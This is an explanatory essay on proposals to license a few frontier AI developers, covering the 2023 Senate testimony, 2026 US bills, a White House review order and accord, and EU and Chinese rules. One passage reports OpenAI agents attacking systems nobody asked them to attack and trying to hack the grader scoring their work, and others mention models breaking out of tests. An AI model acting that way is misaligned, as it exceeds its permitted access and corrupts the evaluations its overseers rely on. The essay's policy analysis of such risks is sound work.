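# Licensing a Small Number of Frontier AI Developers

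## One developer, a few, or anyone

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability currently available. Since 2023, some AI executives, researchers and legislators have proposed requiring these companies to get a licence from a public authority before training or releasing a frontier model. The authority could later withdraw the licence. Few companies can afford to train these models, so few would hold a licence. The result would be a licensed oligopoly, in which a few competing firms hold licences while law, cost or both keep others out.

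An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each has to watch what the others do. The market for large passenger jets is one. Firms in an oligopoly can still compete fiercely. They become a cartel when they agree to restrain competition, for example by fixing prices or dividing up customers, which competition law generally forbids. Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without bribery, because an agency that gets its information and recruits from an industry can come to share the industry's views. Critics of licensing expect it to produce both a cartel and a captured regulator.

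Licensing a few firms is a middle course between a single project and open development. In a single project, one national or international organisation does all frontier training. People who favour this mostly want to end the race between developers, in which each has a reason to skimp on safety because its rivals may not wait. Under open development, anyone with the means may train a model and publish it. Much of this work involves open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) anyone can download, run and modify. Its supporters want to keep a few companies or governments from controlling a technology that everyone will depend on. In his introduction to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Raffi Krikorian compares the present with the years when one company tried to control access to the web. He points out that none of the developers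 he cites as examples asked permission. They include a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a Swiss public consortium that released a national model together with its data and training code.

Supporters of licensing a few developers hope to prevent both reckless development by unaccountable firms and control of the technology by a single developer. The three arrangements can also coexist. A government could license frontier development and leave everything below the frontier open, which is roughly what the earliest proposals recommended.

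### The proposal in 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman first proposed that developers whose systems pass a set level of capability should need a licence from a new regulator, which could revoke it. He also proposed safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, and audits by independent experts.

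Altman said that the easiest threshold for requiring a licence would be the amount of computing that goes into a model, though regulators would have to move it as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on capability, such as whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs or help to create novel biological agents. He wanted start-ups, researchers and open-source projects below the threshold left alone. He wanted the licence to cover future systems on the way to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, and not the models of 2023.

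When Senator Cory Booker asked about corporate concentration, Altman said he expected "a relatively small number of providers" at the leading edge, but he did not ask the senators to fix a number. He saw both benefit and danger in this, since fewer developers are easier to watch but there must be enough of them to give consumers a choice. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, testified beside him and also wanted a safety review before wide deployment, like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But the prospect of a small number of players shaping people's beliefs scared Marcus, and he called regulatory capture an obvious danger, with rules so burdensome that only big companies could meet them. The remaining witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI.

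Six days later Altman and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), about future systems far more capable than any that existed then. They offered two ways to coordinate the leading developers and did not choose between them. Major governments could set up a single project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers could remain rivals but agree to limit how much capability at the frontier grows each year, an idea now called pacing. The three also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new body would inspect any effort above a threshold of capability or computing, require audits, and restrict how developers deploy their systems. They wanted no licences or audits below the threshold.

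The most detailed early treatment, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), followed in July. It listed three building blocks: safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply. Licensing was one option for compliance, alongside voluntary certification and an authority that fines offenders after the fact. The 24 contributors thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and that it might be too heavy for the systems of 2023. They also warned that regulation can strengthen incumbents and that a regulator short of expertise is open to capture. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which would have needed the licences, although the paper did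 not commit their employers to its claims.

### Four things called licensing

People who argue about "licensing AI" often mean different powers. The mildest is registration, in which a developer tells the government that it exists and what it is training, and the government cannot refuse. In practice registration tends to come with conditions. Anderljung and colleagues cite the US programme for dangerous biological agents, which is close to licensing because most people who hold the listed pathogens and toxins must not only register but also follow handling rules, undergo security assessments and submit to inspections.

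A licence for the firm goes further, because the authority judges the organisation and can bar it from operating. In the European Union, for example, banks need authorisation to operate, and supervisors can revoke it. An AI regulator might check whether a company can protect its models from theft, how it assesses risks before a training run, and whether it records safety incidents.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) use a failed California bill, SB 1047, to argue for regulating AI companies and not just their models. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from "thinking" longer before it answered, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics,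 yet its training almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A rule for companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research each year would have covered it. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be, so their argument about whom to regulate does not by itself support a licence.

Approving each model is another separate power, under which a regulator could reject a particular system from a company in good standing. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call this approval regulation and describe three points at which it could apply: training the model, releasing its weights, and opening access through an API, the interface by which customers' software uses a model that stays on the developer's servers. They borrow from older regimes. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and, separately, the manufacture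 of copies. The FDA follows a drug from laboratory studies through clinical trials to monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires permission both to build a reactor and to run it.

Most familiar approvals are required when a product goes on sale. Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons for requiring approval earlier: a thief can steal a model before its release, a developer may use a model internally long before customers see it, and a developer may never intend to sell some models.

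The last power is to cap the number of licences. The government could then refuse a fully qualified applicant because no licences are left. Many people picture such a cap when they hear of a licensed oligopoly, but the 2023 proposals did not include one. Altman wanted a threshold that any number of firms could cross, and Anderljung and colleagues even suggested subsidies to help smaller developers with compliance costs. Most later proposals don't include a cap either, but their proponents expect few licence holders because frontier training is so expensive.

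### Few by cost, few by law

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that, as of July 2025, a frontier system cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and five to ten US firms produced such systems. High costs created this oligopoly, and no statute kept other firms out. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train, newcomers can enter the market.

An oligopoly created by law can outlast the conditions that produced it. The best-known American example is the radio spectrum, which a regulator has to ration because stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, drew on that experience in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), where he called a licence first of all "an act of exclusion". He argued that spectrum licences created quasi-monopolies, that the holders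 turned their economic power into political power, and that the duties attached to broadcast licences, such as diversity of voices and fairness, were weakened at the industry's urging. He wanted a new agency and binding standards for AI, but no licence reserved for the largest developers.

His evidence bears most directly on licences that are scarce by design. Wheeler himself pointed out that AI models are not scarce in that way, and an uncapped licence need not have the same effect, though it still could. Suppose that compliance costs $50 million a year. That would add 5 percent to a billion-dollar training budget, but it may be more than all the money a start-up has. A licence formally open to everyone would then add a legal barrier to the existing financial one, and an outside observer would find it hard to tell which had kept a given newcomer out.

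Wheeler also quoted a leaked Google email whose author thought the barrier was already collapsing. Training and experimentation, the email said, had gone from the work of a major research organisation to "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop". The claim was wrong about the frontier, where costs stayed enormous, but closer to the truth about models a little way behind it.

### Who is at the frontier

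In late 2026 three American companies lead on public tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, combined nine evaluations of coding, science, office work and general knowledge in its October index. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next at 50. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that it placed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra level at the top, with Google closer to the lead than at any time since February. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten firms a year earlier, probably because more firms can produce an expensive frontier system than can lead the rankings. A regulator would therefore cover more companies with a threshold based on spending than with one based on the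 best scores.

The developers of open-weight models come behind the three, and most of the strongest are Chinese: Moonshot AI with its Kimi models, DeepSeek, and Z.ai with its GLM series. Estimates of how far behind they are vary a good deal. In September Mozilla, which campaigns for open development, estimated the lag at about four months and said the best open model was three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index of the time. When Artificial Analysis revised the index in October, the gap grew to twelve points for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released. The best models that anyone could download were 26 points behind.

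Much of that jump came from a change in how the models were measured. The new version has different and in part harder tests, and 60 percent of it now rests on private questions or held-out answers, which developers cannot train on. The earlier gap may therefore have been small partly because models were familiar with the tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, still came first of all models on one of the new version's nine tests, which measures work in a computer terminal.

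A gap in time is easier to interpret than a gap in index points. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was in the lead, a closed model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Older releases fall in the same range, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

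The lag is longer in at least one field that worries regulators, cybersecurity. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the top open model, GLM-5.3, matches the scores that the best closed models reached six to seven months earlier. All these figures compare models that the public can use, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A licence to train would also cover those private models, so the gap between what a licensed firm has in its laboratory and what anyone can download is probably greater than three months.

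## What American proposals would require in 2026

No US company needs federal permission to train or release a frontier model. Three bills would let the government block a model, and legislators published two of them in the first week of December 2026. The White House has built a system without any new law. Developers can submit models for government testing before release, and six companies have signed an accord on safety controls. Some observers think this system already amounts to government approval, while others think it falls well short of that.

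### Three bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares the bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ mainly in who tests the models and what a developer needs before releasing one.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
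|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Stage | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft of 2 December | Revision of a July bill |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations |
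| What a release requires | Government approval | Meeting government safety standards | No binding federal standard |
| How the government blocks a model | Refuses approval | Order from the Commerce Secretary | Emergency order from the Commerce Secretary |

An independent verification organisation is an outside body that examines a developer's safety work, much as an accounting firm audits a company's books.

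None of the bills is likely to pass in its present form. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and unfinished bills lapse with it, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next one.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so a developer with federal approval could still face stricter rules in California or New York. Hashim and colleagues call leaving those laws in place a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. As recently as July, Representative Scott Peters recommended the original FRONTIER Act as a single national standard in place of fifty different state ones, in a statement included in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. States have kept passing AI laws while the Trump administration has tried to remove regulation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*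 from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licence. In his announcement, Schiff aims it at the most advanced and most dangerous AI development (Targeted News Service). Hashim and colleagues describe a full licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Each model would need its own approval, and the regulator would not judge whether the company itself is fit to develop such models.

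The approval also comes late. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would let a developer train a model and use it in its own laboratory for months before applying for approval. It would not address the risks of theft and internal use during those months, for which Anderljung and colleagues wanted earlier checks.

### Evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI draft deals with part of that problem. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before the developer deployed it, even if only to its own staff. The model would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The developer would also be liable for unintended actions its models take against third parties. For instance, if a model broke out of a test and into another firm's systems, the developer could not escape liability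 by showing that nobody had told the model to do so.

Under the outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, developers would also have to write safety frameworks and report incidents, and they would face civil penalties for violations. The government would get an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Beyer says in the release that the sponsors are still asking experts and the relevant committees for comments, so any of these provisions may change.

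The most novel part of the draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, new powers over the pace of AI development. CAISI could require a company to state and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Those inputs would presumably include computing power. CAISI could also require a set level of meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

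In 2023 Altman and his co-founders suggested that the leading developers might agree among themselves to limit how fast capabilities grow. Under the SAFE AI draft, a regulator could impose that limit. Companies that want to slow down together have asked for an antitrust waiver, and they would have less need of one if they were obeying a government order. The hardest part would be deciding how to measure growth in capabilities, which the draft leaves to CAISI. Results can change with the method of measurement. For example, the measured gap between open and closed models widened sharply when Artificial Analysis revised its index.

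Hashim and colleagues consider timing the draft's biggest weakness. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would wait 18 months. If the president signed the bill on the first day of 2027, the standards would apply from July 2028. If the lag for the best open-weight models stays at the roughly three months Raschka measured, anyone could by then have been downloading models as good as today's best public models for more than a year.

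### Audits, a registry and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with Trahan and four others, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's record of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised it. Hashim and colleagues report that she is still talking to Obernolte but that he has not formally joined the new version. They call it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

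The July version defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. California's SB 1047 used the same number. Under Trahan's summary, the total includes computing used for any later substantial modification, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by training a modest model and then improving it with much more computing. A small reasoning model such as o1-mini would probably still fall below the threshold.

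Duties would rise with company size. The legislative tracker PolicyRisk gives one threshold at $50 million and another, for very large firms, at $5 billion in revenue. Companies above these thresholds would have to register, publish a safety framework, submit to an outside audit every year and report safety incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, puts the reporting deadline at 72 hours and points out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve no actual harm. The registry would be public, and large developers would have to disclose their ultimate owners.

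These requirements amount to registration with audits. The government would learn a lot about each developer but could not refuse to register one. The July bill would license the auditors rather than the developers. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these verification organisations, set their conflict-of-interest rules and decide when to revoke a licence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether the auditors remained independent of the companies they audit. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, also on LessWrong, objects that the bill establishes the Under Secretary's post in one line of its definitions but assigns it a long list of rules to write.

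The Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which PolicyRisk summarises as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A company that defied such an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million and possible criminal charges. Deterrence would depend mostly on the threat of prosecution, because $10 million is very little for a frontier developer. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

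### Appeals, and the number of firms

A power to block models is safer if companies can contest its use. The sponsors of the SAFE AI draft promise due process, and American administrative law gives companies some protection under any of the bills. A company can ask a federal court to set aside an agency's final decision as arbitrary or unlawful, unless Congress has ruled that out. But such a case can easily last a year, and a company that won would then be releasing an old model. A good, fast first decision from the regulator would therefore matter more to developers than the right to sue.

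In September, a separate group of senators, John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, was negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain unsafe models and explicitly allow the developer to challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the draft would also impose a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Unlike the other three bills, it would override state AI laws. By mid-September, the negotiators had not published any text and were still arguing about who should run the safety tests.

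Hashim and colleagues mention no cap on the number of developers in any of the three bills they compare, but the sponsors expect the number to be small. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican who co-sponsored the July FRONTIER Act, said it covered only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and left start-ups alone, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bills would therefore regulate an oligopoly that already exists because of high costs.

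The proposals could still make it harder for new companies to become frontier developers. Under MONITOR, a large company waiting for approval of a new model can keep selling its older ones, but a newcomer with a single model has nothing to sell until the approval arrives. A shortage of auditors could also put newcomers at a disadvantage under either of the bills that rely on them. If only a few verification organisations qualify, developers will have to queue for them, and the largest customers may well be served first. The July FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office monitor the capacity of the audit market, apparently because of this risk.

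### Voluntary review before release

While Congress drafts, the executive branch already examines some models before the public gets them. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on early access to frontier models, which Tech Times describes in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The review has several steps:

1. Federal agencies build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities.
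2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold.
3. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
4. If it does, the developer may give federal evaluators access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.

The agencies had 60 days to turn this into a working framework, and the White House finalised one in August. CBS News reported that the White House had still not published it on 10 September. The tests are classified, which makes sense for tests of hacking ability. But the procedure was also unpublished, so a company that had never dealt with the government could not look up what it would have to do.

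On paper, the order does not require approval. Tech Times reports that it imposes no waiting period and creates no licensing or preclearance system. The article also cites lawyers at the firm WilmerHale, who concluded that developers decide whether to take part and when to release their models. A company may release its model on the tenth day of a review, or never submit it.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, draws the opposite conclusion from the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which it says formalised a practice of government approval. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. It showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, and at the government's request it launched only a preview for a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working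 with the government to reach general availability as fast as possible. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The think tank puts "voluntarily" in quotation marks when describing OpenAI's consent. Hashim and colleagues similarly write that MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

Both accounts are accurate, but one covers legal powers and the other covers how a company behaved. A refusal would settle the matter, but OpenAI complied, so the GPT-5.6 case does not show what the government would have done if the company had launched on schedule. OpenAI had reasons to comply even without a legal duty, because frontier developers sell to federal agencies, defence contractors and banks, all of which care what Washington thinks of a supplier. The release of GPT-5.6 therefore looks like approval in practice,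 at least for one model from one company.

Informal approval of this kind is also harder to challenge or check than a formal licensing decision would be. A regulator that refuses a licence normally has to give reasons, which a court can review. A company that agrees to an informal request has no decision to appeal, and its competitors can't check whether the government has treated them all alike.

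### The September accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Trump has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, for which Elon Musk signed as head of its AI developer, xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment, including the risk that a model hacks into systems it was not meant to reach. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an external auditor should check it again, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems found.

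The accord covers more than the June order, which concerns only cyber capabilities in the weeks before release. It also covers training, along with biological and chemical threats, but it creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", Basu reports, whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

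In early December, the companies and the White House task force known as the SI Force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. No deadline applies to the auditors' work, so a company could meet its December commitment to hire an auditor before the auditor had examined anything.

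Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the SI Force. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, who in 2025 took charge of the Pentagon's research arm, the federal personnel office and the Federal Trade Commission, respectively. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, joined them at the meeting that set the dates. All three bills would give the job to the Commerce Department instead.

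The six signatories only partly match the group of frontier developers. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which lead the public rankings, but also Nvidia, which is best known for supplying chips to the others. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer, including Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If Congress later writes those standards into law, every newcomer will have to meet conditions drafted by six established companies.

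### What a licence would add

Several parts of a licensing system are in place. The government tests some models before release and has influenced at least one release date. Leading developers have promised outside audits and board oversight, with deadlines, and they answer to a named group of officials.

The accord lacks the legal force of a licensing system. A company that ignores it or skips the June review breaks no law, pays no fine, and has no permission that the government could revoke. There is no published way for a new developer to join. Mascellino's account of the accord describes no procedure for adding a seventh signatory, and most licensing proposals are also weak on criteria for entry.

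Each bill would supply some of what is missing. MONITOR would require developers to get permission, but only when they release a model. The SAFE AI draft would add binding standards, penalties and control over the pace of development, most of it after a long delay. FRONTIER would create a registry and back emergency orders with penalties. As Hashim and colleagues describe the bills, none would license the company itself, which Altman asked the Senate for in 2023. A regulator that repeatedly rejected a reckless developer's models would therefore have no company licence to revoke.

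### The EU and China

Neither the European Union nor China licenses frontier developers as companies, though China comes close to approving their products. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a developer whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The developer does not have to wait for permission, but the Commission can later fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and require it to restrict or withdraw the model. Under China's rules of August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration before it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch. The rules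 do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so training needs no permission there either. The system has not kept the number of providers small, since the regulator had registered about 300 services by the end of 2024.

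## The case for a few licensed developers

No government has tried licensing a few frontier developers, so the case for it is theoretical. Supporters argue that some models are dangerous enough that nobody should build or release them without permission, and that a regulator can closely watch five developers but not five thousand. They also argue that having several developers gives people alternatives when one fails, lies or is seized, and that prices stay low and access stays broad as long as the developers compete.

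The claim about danger is easier to defend now than it was in 2023. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei explained why he now favours binding rules. He had earlier supported only laws that make developers disclose their safety practices, because rules written before the risks are clear tend to require the wrong precautions. Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that a frontier model could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He now wants such models regulated like aircraft, with independent testers examining every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that accelerates the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, but only on those grounds.

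In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring their work. The damage was minimal, but he fears that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. That forecast is speculative, but the incident is good evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its own agents. It also supports the case for checks before release, since the agents were apparently still under evaluation.

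### Watching a few, and having a choice

Amodei proposes putting outside evaluators inside each frontier company, with the kind of access employees have, as supervisors sometimes work inside banks. They would check how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. If each company needed a team of 20, five companies would need 100 specialists, which is feasible. But 5,000 companies would need 100,000, and that many qualified people almost certainly do not exist.

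Even with only a few companies to oversee, a regulator may not have enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework under which CAISI must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. If CAISI were short of staff, models could therefore be released without a completed evaluation. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, reported in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that much of CAISI's staff had been under a stop-work order for most of the weeks after Mythos appeared. If developers instead had to wait for approval, a slow regulator would cost them sales in the few months after release when, according to Ball, they earn back much of a model's cost. He proposes that the government certify private auditors, who can pay more than the civil service.

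The argument for having several developers comes mostly from Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Rivals have the expertise to notice misconduct at another company and a commercial reason to expose it. They may also compete to look responsible by publishing safety research or building products that customers trust more. Davidson adds that if one company had a safe and profitable method, the others could no longer use the excuse that it can't be done. He accepts that the balance could change once AI can design weapons that could end the world, because one careless company could then cause a catastrophe even if all the others were careful.

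Having several AI suppliers protects customers when one company fails, but much less when the government can stop them all. Ball reports that in June 2026 the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears. Customers could in principle have moved to OpenAI, but the government then had OpenAI restrict GPT-5.6 as well.

The case for a few licensed developers is fairly strong on price and access. Competing companies have to sell good models soon and cheaply, or someone else will. A single project could be ordered to share its models with many resellers, but Hadshar and Davidson point out that such an order would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse. Ball thinks bad outcomes are much more likely if only a narrow group can use frontier AI, because that group will probably be people who are already powerful. His argument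 also applies to a licensing regime that lets companies build models but allows only a hundred approved customers to use them.

### One project or several

Hadshar and Davidson compared a single Western project with several and found fewer clear answers than advocates on either side tend to assume.

| | Likely effect of merging into one project | Why it is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western developers | Less | Regulation could also reduce it, and some rivalry improves safety |
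| Racing with China | Unclear | Pooled computing could extend the US lead, or China could speed up in response |
| Concentration of power | More | Much depends on the project's design, and power may concentrate anyway |
| Security against theft | Unclear | There may be less to defend, but thieves would have more to gain |

Their best guess is that a single project would be worse on balance, because it would concentrate so much power. They hold this view loosely, but they think no one should be very confident in centralisation. They list several ways they could be wrong, for example if only a single project can be made secure, or if regulators fail to restrain competing companies. Their verdict also depends on their estimate that misaligned AI has a less than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which is lower than many people in the field think. Someone who puts the chance at 50 percent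 could agree with every row of the table and still choose the single project, because reducing racing would then matter much more.

They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. In a good version with several projects, a central body might have to approve the training of any significantly more capable model, which would amount to licensing. Davidson has clarified that this would not count as centralisation. He and Hadshar use that word only for a world in which one project does all the pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Rules on who may start a training run leave several projects in existence, and he expects the best versions of a world with several projects to include such rules. He has also come closer than almost anyone to defending a small number of projects for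 its own sake, by saying that two are probably better than one and probably better than six.

A small group might still shrink to one as costs rise, though Hadshar and Davidson doubt that this is inevitable. If the market brings in revenue *R* and each project costs *C*, then *n* projects that share the revenue equally can all cover their costs as long as *R*/*n* is at least *C*. Two projects can therefore cover their costs if revenue is more than twice the cost of one. This calculation is simplified, because competition would lower *R* and the leader would probably take more than an equal share.

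The leading developer could also get further ahead by using its AI to build better AI. To limit its advantage, Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring it to sell cheap access to models close to its best. It might also have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. A licence could include both conditions, although no bill now before Congress appears to do so.

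### Companies that anyone can invest in

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a model similar to a licensed oligopoly. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence, people and governments worldwide could buy their shares, and the host government would set the safety rules. The host would also promise not to nationalise the companies or tax away their profits. Bostrom thinks the present situation is already roughly like this, so his proposal is partly an argument for keeping it.

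Bostrom sees two main advantages in licensing a few developers rather than running a government project. One is a "dual veto", meaning that an action would need the consent of both a company and its government, whereas a state project needs only the government's. The other is that foreigners would get a stake. Bostrom illustrates this with the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If the United States nationalised AI and every American held an equal share, the worldwide figure would be about 0.96, because 95.8 percent of people would have nothing. He estimates the figure for global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92.

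The comparison probably makes Bostrom's model look better than it is. It uses the distribution of all shares, but founders and early investors hold a large part of the leading AI companies. Owning shares is also different from having control. In Bostrom's illustration, each ordinary share carries one vote, while each share of a special class, which could go to founders, carries 1,000.

He takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. If several compete, a company that declines to sell something harmful may lose the business to a rival. He says this gives people who want developers to be able to hold back a reason to keep the number of companies very small. His single-company version could also use licensing, with the government banning unlicensed development and licensing only its chosen company. The legal power that supporters want for overseeing several developers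 could therefore also be used to create a monopoly.

### Who holds this view

Hardly any prominent figures want a legal cap on the number of developers, and most who endorse licensing don't want one either. Soon after Altman made his proposal in 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, echoed it, according to Brookings. The campaign group ControlAI proposes three tiers of licence above set computing thresholds, for developers and operators that meet safety requirements. A Lawfare discussion of licence design treats locking in a handful of powerful companies as a danger.

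Amodei supports much of the arrangement but does not ask for a company licence or a cap. He writes that AI soon "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". Bolt (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* that Amodei prefers joint governance to government control alone. Ball wants auditors to certify the company but leaves open whether certification should be compulsory. Hadshar and Davidson lean towards several regulated projects, though they have the doubts described above.

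Will MacAskill seems to see regulated companies as the second-best option. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he tentatively prefers a project run by a coalition of democracies with a monopoly on frontier training, mainly because a monopolist could slow down more easily. But he worries that the project would concentrate power and make worse decisions than well-regulated companies. Even under his plan, the companies might survive as contractors to the project.

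Critics have attributed this view to others. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard predicted that the proposals of Anderljung and colleagues would close the frontier to everyone outside a few dominant companies, though that was not the paper's aim. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* quotes a paraphrase of Amodei's position: "please, dear legislators, ban my competition". Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, says the AI giants want "cartel-like policy" in Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

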